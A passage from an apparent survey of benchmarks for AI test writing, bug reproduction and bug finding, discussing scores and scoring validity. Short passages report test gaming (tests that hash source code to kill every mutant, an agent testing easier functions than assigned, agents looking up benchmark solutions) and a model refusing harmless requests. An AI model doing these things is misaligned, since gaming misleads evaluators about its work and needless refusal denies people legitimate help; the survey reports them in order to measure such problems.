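Scores have since risen much further. *Testuary* (Kammler and Sobania, 2026) compared several methods on the 45 TestGenEval files that use Python 3.10. The files have 170 to 5,701 lines. Every method that needed a language model used DeepSeek V4 Pro.

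| Method | Line coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Pynguin, a conventional test generator | 44.4% | 11.7% |
| CoverUp, an earlier agent | 90.2% | 68.2% |
| A single prompt, after automatic repair | 94.1% | 70.4% |
| Testuary | over 99.9% | 98.6% |

Better models explain only part of the rise from 35.2% to 94.1% for a single prompt. Kammler and Sobania used only a small part of the benchmark. They also removed faulty lines and failing tests, and let the model replace a suite that was beyond repair, which would eliminate most of the zeros that pulled down GPT-4o's average. But GPT-4o covered only about 55% even without the zeros, so better models probably account for much of the remaining rise. Contamination may also have raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores.

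Testuary reaches the top mutation score, 98.6%, in three steps. It asks the model for 25 separate suites and merges them, which brings the score to 82.9%. An agent then receives a list of the lines and branches that the tests missed. Another agent receives the surviving mutants and writes tests to kill them, which adds 15.4 percentage points. Because the same mutation tool supplies both this agent's feedback and the final score, the 98.6% shows how well a model can fill gaps that are pointed out to it. It does not estimate how many unfamiliar faults the tests would catch.

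Kammler and Sobania also found an unexpected form of cheating, in which some generated tests compared the source code itself, or a fingerprint computed from it, with a fixed value. Such a test kills every mutant because every mutant changes the code, but it doesn't check any behaviour. Testuary removes these tests, and anyone else computing mutation scores for an agent should do the same.

Coverage on TestGenEval is no longer very informative about a strong model, at least on these 45 files. The mutation score still distinguishes between methods, especially on complicated code. On the most complex quarter of the files, CoverUp scored 47.6% and Testuary 95.3%.

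### Languages beyond Python and Java

The shortage of benchmarks was most obvious for languages such as Rust and Go, and XRepoTest has partly addressed it. Le Quang and colleagues collected 3,642 functions in Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby, drawing on 6 to 10 popular projects per language. In the basic setting, the model is given one function and the declaration of its class, and the tests it writes must run inside the original project.

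Scores were low for all 14 models. The highest pass rate in any language was 27%, by Claude 4.5 Sonnet on PHP, and the highest on Rust was 13%. Showing the model the whole file improved scores most reliably. On Go, it raised GPT-5.2's pass rate from 26% to 38% and its line coverage from 41% to 58%.

The failures resemble those in MultiFileTest. In the basic setting, 48% of the Rust attempts failed because the model used functions or types that don't exist or called them wrongly. When the model could see the whole file, that share fell to 36%, while failures from faulty logic or assertions rose from 26% to 31%. Once models can call the project's code correctly, more of the remaining errors are about what result the test should expect.

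Le Quang and colleagues also record an invocation rate, the share of tests that call the assigned function directly. This helps identify when a higher pass rate is misleading. When they gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, access to the full projects on a smaller set of tasks, the pass rate on Go rose from 43% to 98%. On PHP it rose from 48% to 60%, but coverage fell from 50% to 17% and the invocation rate from 99% to 28%, because the agent had tested easier functions instead.

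Researchers cannot always share new data. *VibeCheck* (2026) evaluated tests for 15 student projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, but privacy and licensing rules prevent the release of the projects' code.

### Requests that leave the details open

Most of the datasets above specify exactly which function or file to test, but a request from a colleague is usually vaguer. In the Test Writing part of Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a coding agent gets a project with some important tests missing and a short request describing the behaviour to test. Its 90 tasks come from 11 open-source projects in Go, Python, C and TypeScript, and professional engineers wrote the requests.

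*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks in which an agent writes tests for existing code. One task asks for five tests of the export feature in a program that archives documents, including one to confirm that a second export skips unchanged files but copies a file again if its timestamp has changed. The agent has to find the relevant code, see how the neighbouring tests set things up and decide what else could go wrong. The tasks cover unit tests, integration tests (which check that several parts work together) and acceptance tests of the whole application, on which agents did worst.

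An answer counts only if it passes three checks:

- **Manifest.** The agent submits a list of the tests it added, and a language model checks that the list is accurate. Agents rarely fail here.
- **Mutants.** Every listed test must pass on the working code. The grader then replaces the body of the relevant functions with a stub, a placeholder that does nothing useful, and every listed test must fail.
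- **Rubric.** A language model grades the tests against a list of yes-or-no criteria written by experts, about 17 per task. The answer must meet all the criteria on completeness. Others, on where the tests belong and whether they follow the project's conventions, don't affect the score.

The mutant check is much cruder than a mutation score. For the parcel function, the stub might return 0. Tests at 3 kg and 20 kg would both fail on that stub and so satisfy the check, even though neither tries 10 kg. Raghavendra and colleagues call the check "a coarse necessary signal".

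Checking whether tests fail on a stub catches weak assertions. In one task, the stub for a mail-handling function always returned 0. GPT-5.4 tested the function on messages that the program had already seen, for which it should return 0 and do nothing else, so the test passed on the stub. The reference tests instead checked that the function had marked messages as read, deleted them or moved them. Raghavendra and colleagues repeatedly found that agents test what the code should do, but seldom what it should not do or what should stay unchanged.

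The rubric has to cover problems that the stub can't detect. For example, a rubric for the parcel function could require a test at exactly 10 kg. The score then depends on which cases the experts think matter, so a sensible test suite that covers different cases can fail. To limit this problem, three experts reviewed each task, and the team removed any criterion that at least two of them found invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

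The score also depends on the model that does the grading. The chosen grader, Claude Opus 4.5, agreed closely with humans on a sample of 200 judgements from all three parts of SWE Atlas, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Agreement between grading models was lower, at 0.74 to 0.84, so scores from different graders shouldn't be compared directly.

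When Raghavendra and colleagues published their results in 2026, the best score was GPT-5.4's 44.4%. By November, five newer models on the leaderboard had passed 50%:

| Model | Agent software | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Fable-5.1 | Claude Code | 67.0% ± 5.3 |
| Opus 5 | Claude Code | 62.2% ± 5.6 |
| Fable-5 | Claude Code | 55.6% ± 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 53.7% ± 5.9 |
| GPT 6 Astra | Codex | 50.7% ± 5.9 |
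| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 44.4% ± 6.0 |

With only 90 tasks and three attempts at each, the margins of error are wide, and the three models between 50% and 56% are too close to rank. Scores also depend on the agent software. GPT-5.4 scored 40.0% with mini-SWE-agent, a program that does little more than let a model run commands. Fable-5 refused some harmless requests because they triggered its security filters, and Scale Labs counted these refusals as failures. Older and newer entries may not be strictly comparable, because Scale Labs changed the tasks in July 2026 after finding that agents looked up the solutions.

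Raghavendra and colleagues report that better models write fewer, more precise tests. Models that wrote many tests failed the mutant check more often, and GPT-5.4, one of the strongest models in the comparison, wrote the fewest. The scoring rule probably explains part of this pattern, because a single irrelevant test that still passes on the stub fails the whole answer, so each extra test adds a chance of failure. On TestSuiteBench, where extra valid tests can only raise the mutation score, a common fault was that suites were too small. The finding also predates every model that now scores above 50%. It is a good reason not to treat a long test file as a sign of quality, but it gives little support for choosing a model because it writes few tests.

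### Matching a dataset to a purpose

| Purpose | Dataset | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a tool with earlier Java results on real bugs | Defects4J | State how you chose the methods and which version the model saw |
| Try a tool on a wide variety of Java classes | SF110 | Name the classes, since samples differ |
| Check cheaply that an evaluation set-up works | HumanEval | Say whether the model saw the docstring, and don't treat the result as a measure of skill |
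| See whether a model can find an input that reaches a given line or branch | TestEval, targeted tasks | Overall coverage is at its ceiling |
| Measure how much surrounding Java code helps | TestBench | A third of the functions are standard algorithms |
| Score complete test suites for large Python files | TestGenEval | Use the mutation score, and remove tests that inspect the source code |
| Separate set-up mistakes from weak tests in Python, Java or JavaScript | MultiFileTest | Report coverage before and after repair |
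| Evaluate tests in Rust, Go, Julia, PHP or Ruby | XRepoTest | Report the invocation rate beside the pass rate |
| Judge a coding agent on realistic, loosely worded requests | SWE Atlas Test Writing | Keep the grading model and agent software the same |

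## Data for reproducing a reported bug

Fewer datasets exist for reproducing a reported bug than for writing tests for existing code, but more of them are large, realistic and share a scoring rule. Evaluators can choose from several thousand tasks, which have covered eight programming languages since September 2026. The remaining problem is mostly validity, because a test can satisfy the scoring rule without being a good test, and a high score is weak evidence of how a model would handle unreported bugs.

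### Two runs for each test

Take the complaint "You charged me 8 for a parcel of exactly 10 kg." A benchmark task built on it would go like this:

1. The model receives the complaint and the whole project as it stood before the fix.
2. It locates the pricing function, finds where the project keeps its tests, and adds one asserting that 10 kg costs 5.
3. The grader runs this test on the unfixed code, where it should fail.
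4. The grader applies the developers' fix, which the model has not seen, and runs the test again. This time it should pass.

Scoring a test by running it on the code before and after the fix takes little work because nobody has to read the test or create mutants. It is also fairly objective, since the verdict depends on a fix that the project's own developers accepted. The run on the fixed code matters because a test can fail on the unfixed code for reasons unrelated to the bug. For example, a test that misspells the function's name fails on both versions and gets no credit.

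### LIBRO, the first attempt with a language model

*Large Language Models are Few-shot Testers* (Kang, Yoon and Yoo, 2022) starts from the observation that developers often write tests to reproduce reported bugs. In the median of 300 open-source Java projects, the tests developers had added while dealing with issues amounted to 28% of the size of the current test suite. Earlier tools could mostly reproduce only crashes, which a test can detect without an assertion.

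The tool LIBRO gave Codex a bug report and two worked examples, and asked it 50 times for a test. It put each test into the existing test file with the most similar vocabulary, added missing imports and ran the test on the buggy code. It then grouped the tests that failed with the same error, on the theory that agreement between attempts suggests they reproduce the bug. Finally, it ranked the tests for a developer to read.

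LIBRO reproduced 251 of 750 bugs from Defects4J, or 33%. At least one of its tests failed on the buggy code for 570 of the bugs, but in more than half of those cases the failures were unrelated to the bug or the test expected the wrong result. A developer who has no fix yet can't check whether a test passes on the fixed code, so LIBRO ranks its tests. The top-ranked test reproduced the bug in 149 cases.

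The number of attempts per bug makes a large difference. With 10 attempts instead of 50, LIBRO typically reproduced 173 bugs. In *Automatic Generation of Test Cases based on Bug Reports*, Plein, Ouédraogo and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT only the report and a one-line instruction, and 6% of its single attempts on Defects4J reports succeeded.

The Defects4J tests might have been in Codex's training data, so Kang and colleagues also collected 31 reports filed after that data's cutoff date. LIBRO reproduced 10 of them, or 32%. This is reassuringly close to the 33% on Defects4J, but the match is partly due to chance. Thirteen of the reports came from one project, Checkstyle, whose tests rely on external files that LIBRO had no access to. LIBRO reproduced none of those 13 and 10 of the other 18.

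### SWT-Bench

SWT-Bench, which Mündler and colleagues made by reversing SWE-bench, moved the task to Python and whole projects. The full set has 1,983 issues, but most published scores use one of two subsets, Lite (276 issues) or Verified (433 issues). *DPIAgent* (2026) uses Verified, which has more issues and has been through more checks, and describes this choice as common practice.

The main score is the success rate, the share of issues that the model's tests reproduce, with none failing on the fixed code. The second score, change coverage, shows how close the failed attempts came. It considers only the lines that the developers' patch removed or added, leaving out any that can't run, such as documentation:

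change coverage = (removed lines that the new tests run + added lines that the new tests run) / (all removed lines + all added lines)

To measure change coverage, the grader checks removed lines on the old code and added lines on the fixed code. A line counts if the new tests increase the number of times it runs, even if the project's existing tests already cover it. In the parcel example, the fix removes the line with `<` and adds the line with `<=`. A test at 3 kg runs both lines, so it gets 100% change coverage without reproducing the bug. The measure shows that a model found the right place in the code, which is useful for diagnosis, but it can't replace the success rate.

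Scores in 2024 were low. On Lite, GPT-4 reproduced only 3.6% of the issues when given a single prompt, partly because more than half of its answers weren't valid edits to a file. An adapted version of LIBRO reached 14.1%. SWE-agent, a coding agent designed for fixing bugs, reached 15.9%, or 18.5% when instructed to run its tests before submitting them.

Much of the early difficulty was in fitting a test into an unfamiliar project. In one experiment, telling GPT-4 which test file to edit raised its success rate from 8.1% to 15.1%, while showing it the correct patch raised the rate only to 10.5%.

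Reproducing an issue also turned out to be a different problem from fixing it. SWE-agent reproduced 44 of the Lite issues and fixed 50, but it did both for only seven. About eight would be expected if the two outcomes were unrelated.

### Using the tests to filter patches

In the SWT-Bench paper, Mündler and colleagues used generated tests to filter out bad patches. They had SWE-agent write both a patch and tests for each issue, then kept only the patches that passed all of SWE-agent's own tests. Of these, 47.8% were correct, more than twice the share without the filter.

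The filter also discarded four out of five correct patches. SWE-agent had only about 50 correct patches before filtering, so roughly 10 remained, and the doubling is based on few cases. A team that spends a lot of time reviewing wrong patches might accept that loss, but one that wants as many bugs fixed as possible would not.

Using tests to choose between candidate fixes can be harmful if the tests are poor. *M2.1*, from the Chinese AI developer MiniMax, describes how an earlier model, M1, chose between its own candidate fixes by running tests it had written. The tests were too simple, and the model selected many incorrect fixes.

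### Scores since 2024

Scores rose quickly, though the published figures are hard to line up:

| System | Year | Subset | Issues reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with GPT-4, told to run its tests | 2024 | Lite | 18.5% |
| ReProAgent | 2026 | Lite | 58.4% |
| ReProAgent | 2026 | Verified | 70.3% |
| OpenHands | 2025 | Verified | 75.8% |
| LogicStar | 2025 | Verified | 84% |

The two results in *ReProAgent* (2026) show why the subset matters, since the same tool scored 12 percentage points higher on Verified than on Lite. The paper compares the 70.3% with a previous best of 62.4%. But LogicStar's *SWT-Bench Verified* (2025) had already reported 75.8% for the team behind OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, and 84% for LogicStar's own system. LogicStar also helped create the benchmark. An entry from Mistral AI later reached 89.1% on SWT-Bench's leaderboard.

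The leading models now have similar scores. MiniMax lists 80.7% for GPT-5.2, 80.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 79.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, differences too small to justify choosing one over another. Targeted training can raise scores substantially. In the same table, MiniMax-M2 scored 32.8%. Its successor, which MiniMax trained on test-writing tasks made from GitHub pull requests, scored 69.3%, while its score for fixing bugs on SWE-bench Verified rose by only 3 to 6 points.

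### TDD-Bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks that passed a check by human annotators working for OpenAI. The annotators rejected tasks with vague issues, unreliable environments, or tests so specific that they would reject a valid fix. In *TDD-Bench Verified*, Ahmed, Hirzel and colleagues (2024) filtered these 500 again. They dropped seven whose environment they couldn't recreate and 44 whose developer-written tests didn't go from failing to passing or didn't run any of the changed lines, which left 449 tasks.

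TDD-Bench Verified is much stricter than the full SWT-Bench, but it draws on the same 500 tasks as SWT-Bench's Verified subset. At least 382 issues are therefore in both, so good results on the two are not independent evidence. Nearly half of TDD-Bench Verified, 212 issues, comes from a single project, the web framework Django.

TDD-Bench Verified and SWT-Bench differ more in their scoring than in their data. TDD-Bench Verified runs only the tests that the model submitted, whereas SWT-Bench may run the entire test file. For each issue, TDD-Bench Verified multiplies the fail-to-pass result (0 or 1) by the share of changed lines that the tests cover, so a test that reproduces the bug but covers only some of the changed lines earns partial credit.

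One Django issue shows why it is useful to measure how much of the changed code a test covers, as well as whether the test reproduces the bug. Django wrongly treated two fields as equal if different model classes had inherited them from the same parent. GPT-4o's test checked that the fields were no longer equal. The developers' test also checked how the fields sort, which the fix had changed too. Both tests failed before the fix and passed after it, but GPT-4o's covered 71% of the changed lines and the developers' covered 96%.

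Multiplying by coverage changed the score little, because most tests that reproduced a bug also covered over 90% of the changed lines. GPT-4o produced fail-to-pass tests for 23.6% of the issues, and its combined score was 22.6. The plain success rate is easier to explain and loses little information here.

### Java and six more languages

*Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (Ahmed and Shinnar, 2026) introduces TDD-Bench-Java, a benchmark of 250 issues from 13 open-source projects. The paper's tool writes six candidate tests for each issue, most of them from reworded versions of the issue, and picks one. It reproduced 43.6% of the issues with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46.4% with GPT-5.2.

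A simpler version of the tool, which writes a single candidate test, reproduced 4% of 150 issues from a private Java project at IBM, compared with 40% on the public data. Contamination is one possible reason for the gap, but the private issues also had much shorter descriptions, and 84% of them were requests for new features, compared with 29% of the public ones. A test for a new feature often has to call a class that doesn't exist yet, and the model can't predict its name.

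When Ahmed and Shinnar added the names of the new classes and functions to the issues, the score on the private data rose to 20%. For the 24 actual bugs it was 46%, about the same as for bugs in the public data. Because there were so few bugs and the added names came from the finished fix, this is weak evidence that public scores carry over to private bug reports. The results are stronger evidence that public scores don't carry over to a company's issue tracker as a whole.

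*Multi-SWT-Bench* covers the widest range of languages. Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SWT-Bench*, assembled 1,963 issues in eight languages and tested models on a subset of 340:

| Language | Issues in the full set | Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | GPT-6 Astra with Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 474 | 82.5% | 67.5% |
| Rust | 120 | 71.1% | 57.8% |
| C | 127 | 70.0% | 55.0% |
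| TypeScript | 224 | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| JavaScript | 356 | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| Go | 425 | 62.2% | 44.4% |
| C++ | 126 | 52.5% | 45.0% |
| Java | 111 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| All | 1,963 | 65.3% | 56.5% |

Every combination of model and agent software scored higher on Python than its average across languages, so a Python score is likely to overstate how well a model will do in another language. The figures for individual languages are rough because each is based on only about 40 issues. Task size also varies by language. The developers' own tests changed an average of 294 lines for a C++ issue, compared with 24 for a Python issue.

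The choice of agent software can affect results more than the choice of model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 11.8% of the issues with one agent program and 55.3% with another, so comparisons between models on this benchmark should use the same agent software.

### When the rule gets it wrong

Fail-to-pass scoring can reward a test that has nothing to do with the report. Suppose the developers' fix also made the parcel function reject negative weights. A test for a weight of −1 would then fail before the fix and pass after it, without testing 10 kg. In Java, an unrelated test could also earn credit merely by calling something the fix introduces, because Ahmed and Shinnar count a test that won't build on the old code as failing. They have good reason to, since a sound test for a new feature won't build on the old code either.

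Other tests are so narrow that few fixes apart from the official one would pass them. Ahmed and Shinnar give an example from a Java library, where a user reported that a method for fetching an empty text sometimes returned nothing and sometimes an empty array. The developers' test checks that the result has length zero each time, while the model's test requires the same object each time. The model's test counts as a success because the official fix passes it, but it would reject a fix that returned two separate empty arrays.

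Nobody has measured how often this happens on these benchmarks. An evaluator can look for such tests by running each test on other correct fixes, such as patches coding agents have written for the same issue.

The rule also rejects some reasonable tests. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani et al., 2026) classifies 435 failed attempts by two open-source tools. One test had sound logic but listed two names in the opposite order from the program's output. Other attempts failed for reasons that have little to do with testing skill, such as an unrecognised command-line option or a to-do list submitted in place of a test. Mechanical failures and faulty implementations were more common than misunderstood issues.

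A model can also reproduce a bug and still fail the issue because another of its tests fails on the fixed code. In Kusama and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 5 wrote at least one fail-to-pass test for 79.4% of the issues, but its success rate was 65.3%, so this happened on about one issue in seven. The penalty is sensible, since it stops models from guessing and developers don't want broken tests. But reporting both figures shows how often a model failed to reproduce the bug and how often it failed only because of another test.

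### A by-product of bug-fixing benchmarks

Reproduction benchmarks are plentiful because somebody else had already done the expensive part. A benchmark for fixing bugs needs an issue, the code before and after the fix, the developers' tests and a runnable environment. A reproduction benchmark needs the same things, with the patch and the tests swapping roles. Most tasks survive the conversion:

| Bug-fixing source | Tasks | Reproduction benchmark | Tasks kept |
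|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | SWT-Bench | 1,983 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | TDD-Bench Verified | 449 |
| Java tasks from Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench | 293 | TDD-Bench-Java | 250 |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 2,132 | Multi-SWT-Bench | 1,963 |

Most of the tasks lost in conversion are ones where the developers' own tests didn't behave as expected or the environment was unreliable. Other bug-fixing benchmarks should be just as easy to convert, so the supply of bug-reproduction data will probably keep growing.

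The converted data have the same limits as the originals. SWE-bench kept only issues with a fail-to-pass test, so the data exclude bugs that are hard to test automatically and bugs that nobody wrote a test for.

Scores for reproducing bugs have not risen as high as scores for fixing them. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% on bug fixing, while the model reproduced 82.5% of the Python issues in Kusama and colleagues' evaluation. The two evaluations use different issues and agent software, and bug fixing has no equivalent of the rule against stray failing tests, so the gap doesn't prove that reproduction is harder. Still, the lower scores mean that reproduction benchmarks can distinguish between models that bug-fixing benchmarks no longer can.

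### What the report gives away

Whoever reported the bug has already found and described it, which is often most of a tester's work. According to one report in Defects4J, some "equals" methods in the MathUtils class return true when both arguments are NaN ("not a number"), which contradicts the relevant standard. The report includes the code, the input, the wrong result and the oracle, so Codex only had to translate it into two assertions.

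Scores vary with how much information a bug report contains. Mündler and colleagues found that longer issues were generally easier to reproduce, except for the very longest. They also acknowledge that SWT-Bench doesn't measure whether a model can find edge cases or increase the test coverage of a whole project.

Popular rankings don't always separate reproducing a reported bug from finding one. *The OpenHands Index* ranks models on software engineering, and its "Software Testing" category consists of SWT-Bench alone. In an update to the index, Michelini and Neubig call Claude the "run-away winner" in that category and credit it with strong debugging skills. The result supports only the narrower claim that Claude was best at turning a written report into a test. Yao and colleagues' coding agents were far worse at finding the bug in the first place.

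## Data for finding unreported bugs and testing against a specification

Before 2026, there was almost no public data for testing whether language models can find unreported bugs or write tests from a specification. At least seven benchmarks for these tasks appeared that year, so the main problem is no longer a lack of benchmarks. The new benchmarks have no common scoring rule, and most also have a validity problem. Nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real program, so an agent that reports a bug missing from a benchmark's list may still be right.

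### Scoring against an incomplete list

Suppose an agent inspects the parcel function and reports that a parcel of −1 kg costs 5, when the function should reject it. No customer has complained about this and the developers have never fixed it, so no list of known bugs includes it. A grader who counts the report as a false alarm may be penalizing a correct finding, but accepting it requires some other way to tell real bugs from the agent's mistakes.

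Evaluators usually score findings by recall, the share of the listed bugs that the agent found, and precision, the share of the agent's findings that are on the list. Suppose the carrier's software contains ten bugs, of which the developers have listed four. An agent reports five findings: one listed bug, three real but unlisted bugs, and one mistake.

| | Against the list of four | Against all ten bugs |
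|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 of 4 (25%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Precision | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

Precision measured against an incomplete list of bugs is too low whenever the agent finds real bugs that aren't on the list. Recall can be too high or too low. It is a fair estimate only if the recorded bugs resemble the unrecorded ones, and they may not, since developers mostly record bugs that somebody has noticed.

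A benchmark builder can get a complete list of bugs by planting them. Some builders instead use bugs that developers fixed later and accept that the list has gaps. Others count only failures that almost everyone would call bugs, such as crashes.

### Planted faults and a written specification

TestSuiteBench, by Egashira and colleagues, contains 165 command-line applications for testing against a specification. The agent never sees the applications. The specifications are typically about 5,600 words long. Egashira and colleagues planted the faults, and each application has 74 mutants on average.

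Conventional tools make mutants by changing operators or numbers wherever they can, so a mutant may break several requirements or none. Egashira and colleagues started from the requirements instead:

1. A program pairs each section of the specification with up to six reference tests that check behaviour described there.
2. For each pair, a coding agent changes the application so that it violates that behaviour and, as far as possible, nothing else.
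3. The researchers keep the three most precise mutants per section, have an agent refine them, and run all the reference tests on the result. They drop a mutant if the intended test doesn't fail or if more than 20% of the others do.

Of the final mutants, 73% fail exactly one reference test, so each of these checks whether a suite covers one particular requirement. Mutants this precise can easily become too narrow. One early version misbehaved only when given the three website names that appeared in the reference test, so a good test with other names would have missed it. The researchers therefore told the agent to change the underlying logic and not to copy values from the test.

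Mutation scores varied widely between models:

| Model | Mutation score | Valid tests | Cost per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | $0.03 |

An unclear specification could explain the low scores, since an agent that is unsure of the right answer may avoid writing the test. To check, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a compiled copy of the reference program. Sol could run it on any input to see the correct output but couldn't read the source code. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

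A tester with a working copy of the parcel program could find out that 10 kg costs 5, but only by thinking to try 10 kg. The null result therefore suggests that Sol's main difficulty was deciding what to test rather than working out the expected answer. This is good evidence about Sol but weaker evidence about the other models, which didn't get the same trial. Sol is also an extreme case, because its suites were about 80% smaller than the reference suites. Some of its shortfall came from doing too little work, since raising its reasoning effort, a setting for how long a model reasons, from the lowest level to the highest increased its mutation score from 31.3% to 46.5%.

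Small suites can't fully explain the missed mutants, though. Opus 5 wrote only about 9% fewer tests than the reference suites contain, but it still missed 44.5% of the mutants. The combined suites of Opus 5, Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 41%.

Some tests missed mutants because their input never triggered the bug, and others because their assertions were too weak to detect it. One mutant of a code-search tool ignored every file after the first. Opus 5 caught it with a test that supplied two files, while Sol's tests supplied only one. Another mutant produced a script for the wrong command shell. Opus 5's test requested the right kind of script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands, so the mutant passed.

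TestSuiteBench avoids the incomplete list but is somewhat less realistic. Its specifications are unusually good because the researchers derived them from the reference tests and revised them until they attributed fewer than 5% of the generated tests' failures to the text. For 30 applications with extensive official documentation, they gave Sol that documentation instead. Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%, probably in part because the documentation omits some of the behaviour that the mutants break. TestSuiteBench scores therefore probably overstate how well an agent would test from ordinary documentation.

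The specifications also inherit the faults of the reference programs, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would notice a real bug that the specification treats as correct behavior. A later section covers whether mutants like these are good substitutes for real bugs.

### Documentation and real bugs

A few months earlier, *TestExplora* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had combined written documentation with real bugs. In each of its 2,389 tasks, drawn from 482 projects, a model is given the documentation of certain functions and writes tests to expose places where the code departs from it. The model succeeds if at least one test fails on the original code and passes after a fix that the model hasn't seen.

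The best model exposed 16.06% of the bugs. GPT-5-mini reached 17.27% as a coding agent that could explore the project, and 29.7% with five attempts. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

Two features of TestExplora limit what a high score would mean. Most of the functions had no adequate documentation, so Liu and colleagues had an agent write it. Machine-written documentation is a risky oracle, because an agent that sees the buggy code can describe the bug as intended, and one that sees the fixed code can reveal the answer. The success rule, unlike SWT-Bench's, also doesn't penalise other tests that fail on the fixed code, so a model can raise its score by guessing. The share of tests that pass on the fixed code is a separate score, and anyone using TestExplora should report both scores.

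### What maintainers fixed next

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) covers finding bugs across whole projects. It takes 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and looks at the bugs their maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. If a maintainer fixed a bug in 2026 that was already there on that date, an agent auditing the old code could have found it.

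They built the list in five steps:

1. Sort through 13,254 commits, the recorded changes to the projects, and keep the 4,296 that fix a bug.
2. Split these into 4,763 candidate bugs, since one commit can fix several.
3. Trace the affected code back to January 2025, and drop bugs in code that didn't exist yet. This leaves 3,345.
4. Have a coding agent with access to the project's history check that each bug was already present, which leaves 2,501.
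5. Merge duplicates, for a final list of 2,457.

A bug can be on this list without an issue or a test, so PROBE includes kinds of bugs that SWE-bench's method leaves out. But language models made most of the decisions, and some were wrong. A second check by an agent rejected 209 entries, or 8.5%. The researchers examined 100 entries by hand and rejected 12, only six of which the agent had also rejected. Because the two checks agreed little better than chance, the researchers kept the whole list. Roughly one entry in ten is probably wrong, which is tolerable for ranking models but makes a perfect score unattainable.

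To score an audit, a language model compares each finding with the listed bugs and judges whether fixing one would also fix the other. This step looks reliable because, in a trial with 67 expert-confirmed matches, the judge found 65 or 66 in each of five runs and added at most one false match.

Agents given a whole project and a simple prompt reported very little. Paina and colleagues therefore divided the projects into 740 sets of files, ran a separate session on each set, and supplied background notes on the project. Some of the results on all 20 projects were:

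| Model and method | Recall | Precision | Findings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 20.8% | 6.7% | 8,285 | $1,185 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, highest effort | 17.3% | 7.1% | 6,636 | $131 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 15.9% | 4.8% | 8,372 | $164 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15.2% | 8.1% | 5,019 | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.9% | 5.8% | 3,472 | $421 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, one session per project | 0.9% | 32.3% | 65 | $1 |

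Nine of the ten models audited all 20 projects, and Sol had the highest recall among them, at 20.8%. The tenth, Claude Opus 5, audited only five of the projects, where its recall of 21.2% was level with that of Sol at medium effort. Recall rose almost in step with the number of findings. The last row has few findings, which often match what maintainers fixed, but its recall is very low.

### Why low precision was mostly not false alarms

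Even a perfect agent would score well below 100% precision, so 7% is less poor than it looks. The list is incomplete because maintainers were still fixing bugs from the January 2025 code when the 18 months ended. By extending the rate of fixes, Paina and colleagues estimated that maintainers would fix 5,200 to 5,900 of these bugs within five years and 7,200 to 9,400 within ten. Only 2,457 of them are on the list, so an agent that reported exactly the bugs fixed within either period would have a precision of 26% to 47%.

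Even that ceiling assumes that a perfect agent would leave out every real bug that maintainers never fix, and nobody knows how many of those there are. The three curves the researchers fitted to the same data agree fairly well over five years, but their estimates of how many bugs maintainers would ever fix range from about 13,000 to 748,000.

The researchers also checked whether the unlisted findings were real. A panel of language models took 100 findings from each of nine models and tried to demonstrate each bug by running the code. Excluding inconclusive cases, the panel confirmed 84% of the findings that weren't on the list and 96% of those that were. One of the researchers graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with it on 93% of the 131 where both reached a decision. At least one of them couldn't settle the other 49, more than a quarter of the sample, even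 with the code at hand. Still, the results are strong evidence that most of the findings were real bugs.

They were bugs of a different kind, however:

| Type of bug | Share of agents' findings | Share of maintainers' fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 18.5% | 9.9% |
| Unusual values, such as empty ones, not handled | 13.9% | 9.1% |
| No code for a kind of input that the program should support | 7.7% | 18.0% |
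| Missing entry in a lookup table | 0.7% | 5.1% |

The parcel bug, `<` instead of `<=`, is the sort that agents tend to find. Maintainers more often fixed bugs that show up only in a particular environment or when a person looks at the output, probably because agents mostly read code while maintainers hear from people who use the program. Agents and maintainers also differ within each type of bug. Two runs of Luna typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as either did with the maintainers' list.

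So PROBE's recall is a fair measure of whether an agent finds the bugs that maintainers will fix, but a doubtful measure of its general ability to find bugs. Which measure an evaluator needs depends on the purpose. Paina and colleagues calculate that maintainers, at their present pace, would leave more than two-thirds of the agents' valid findings unfixed for at least a decade. A team with little time for repairs might reasonably ignore such findings. But maintainers can't fix a bug they don't know about, so a long delay doesn't prove that a bug is unimportant.

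### Finding and fixing in one task

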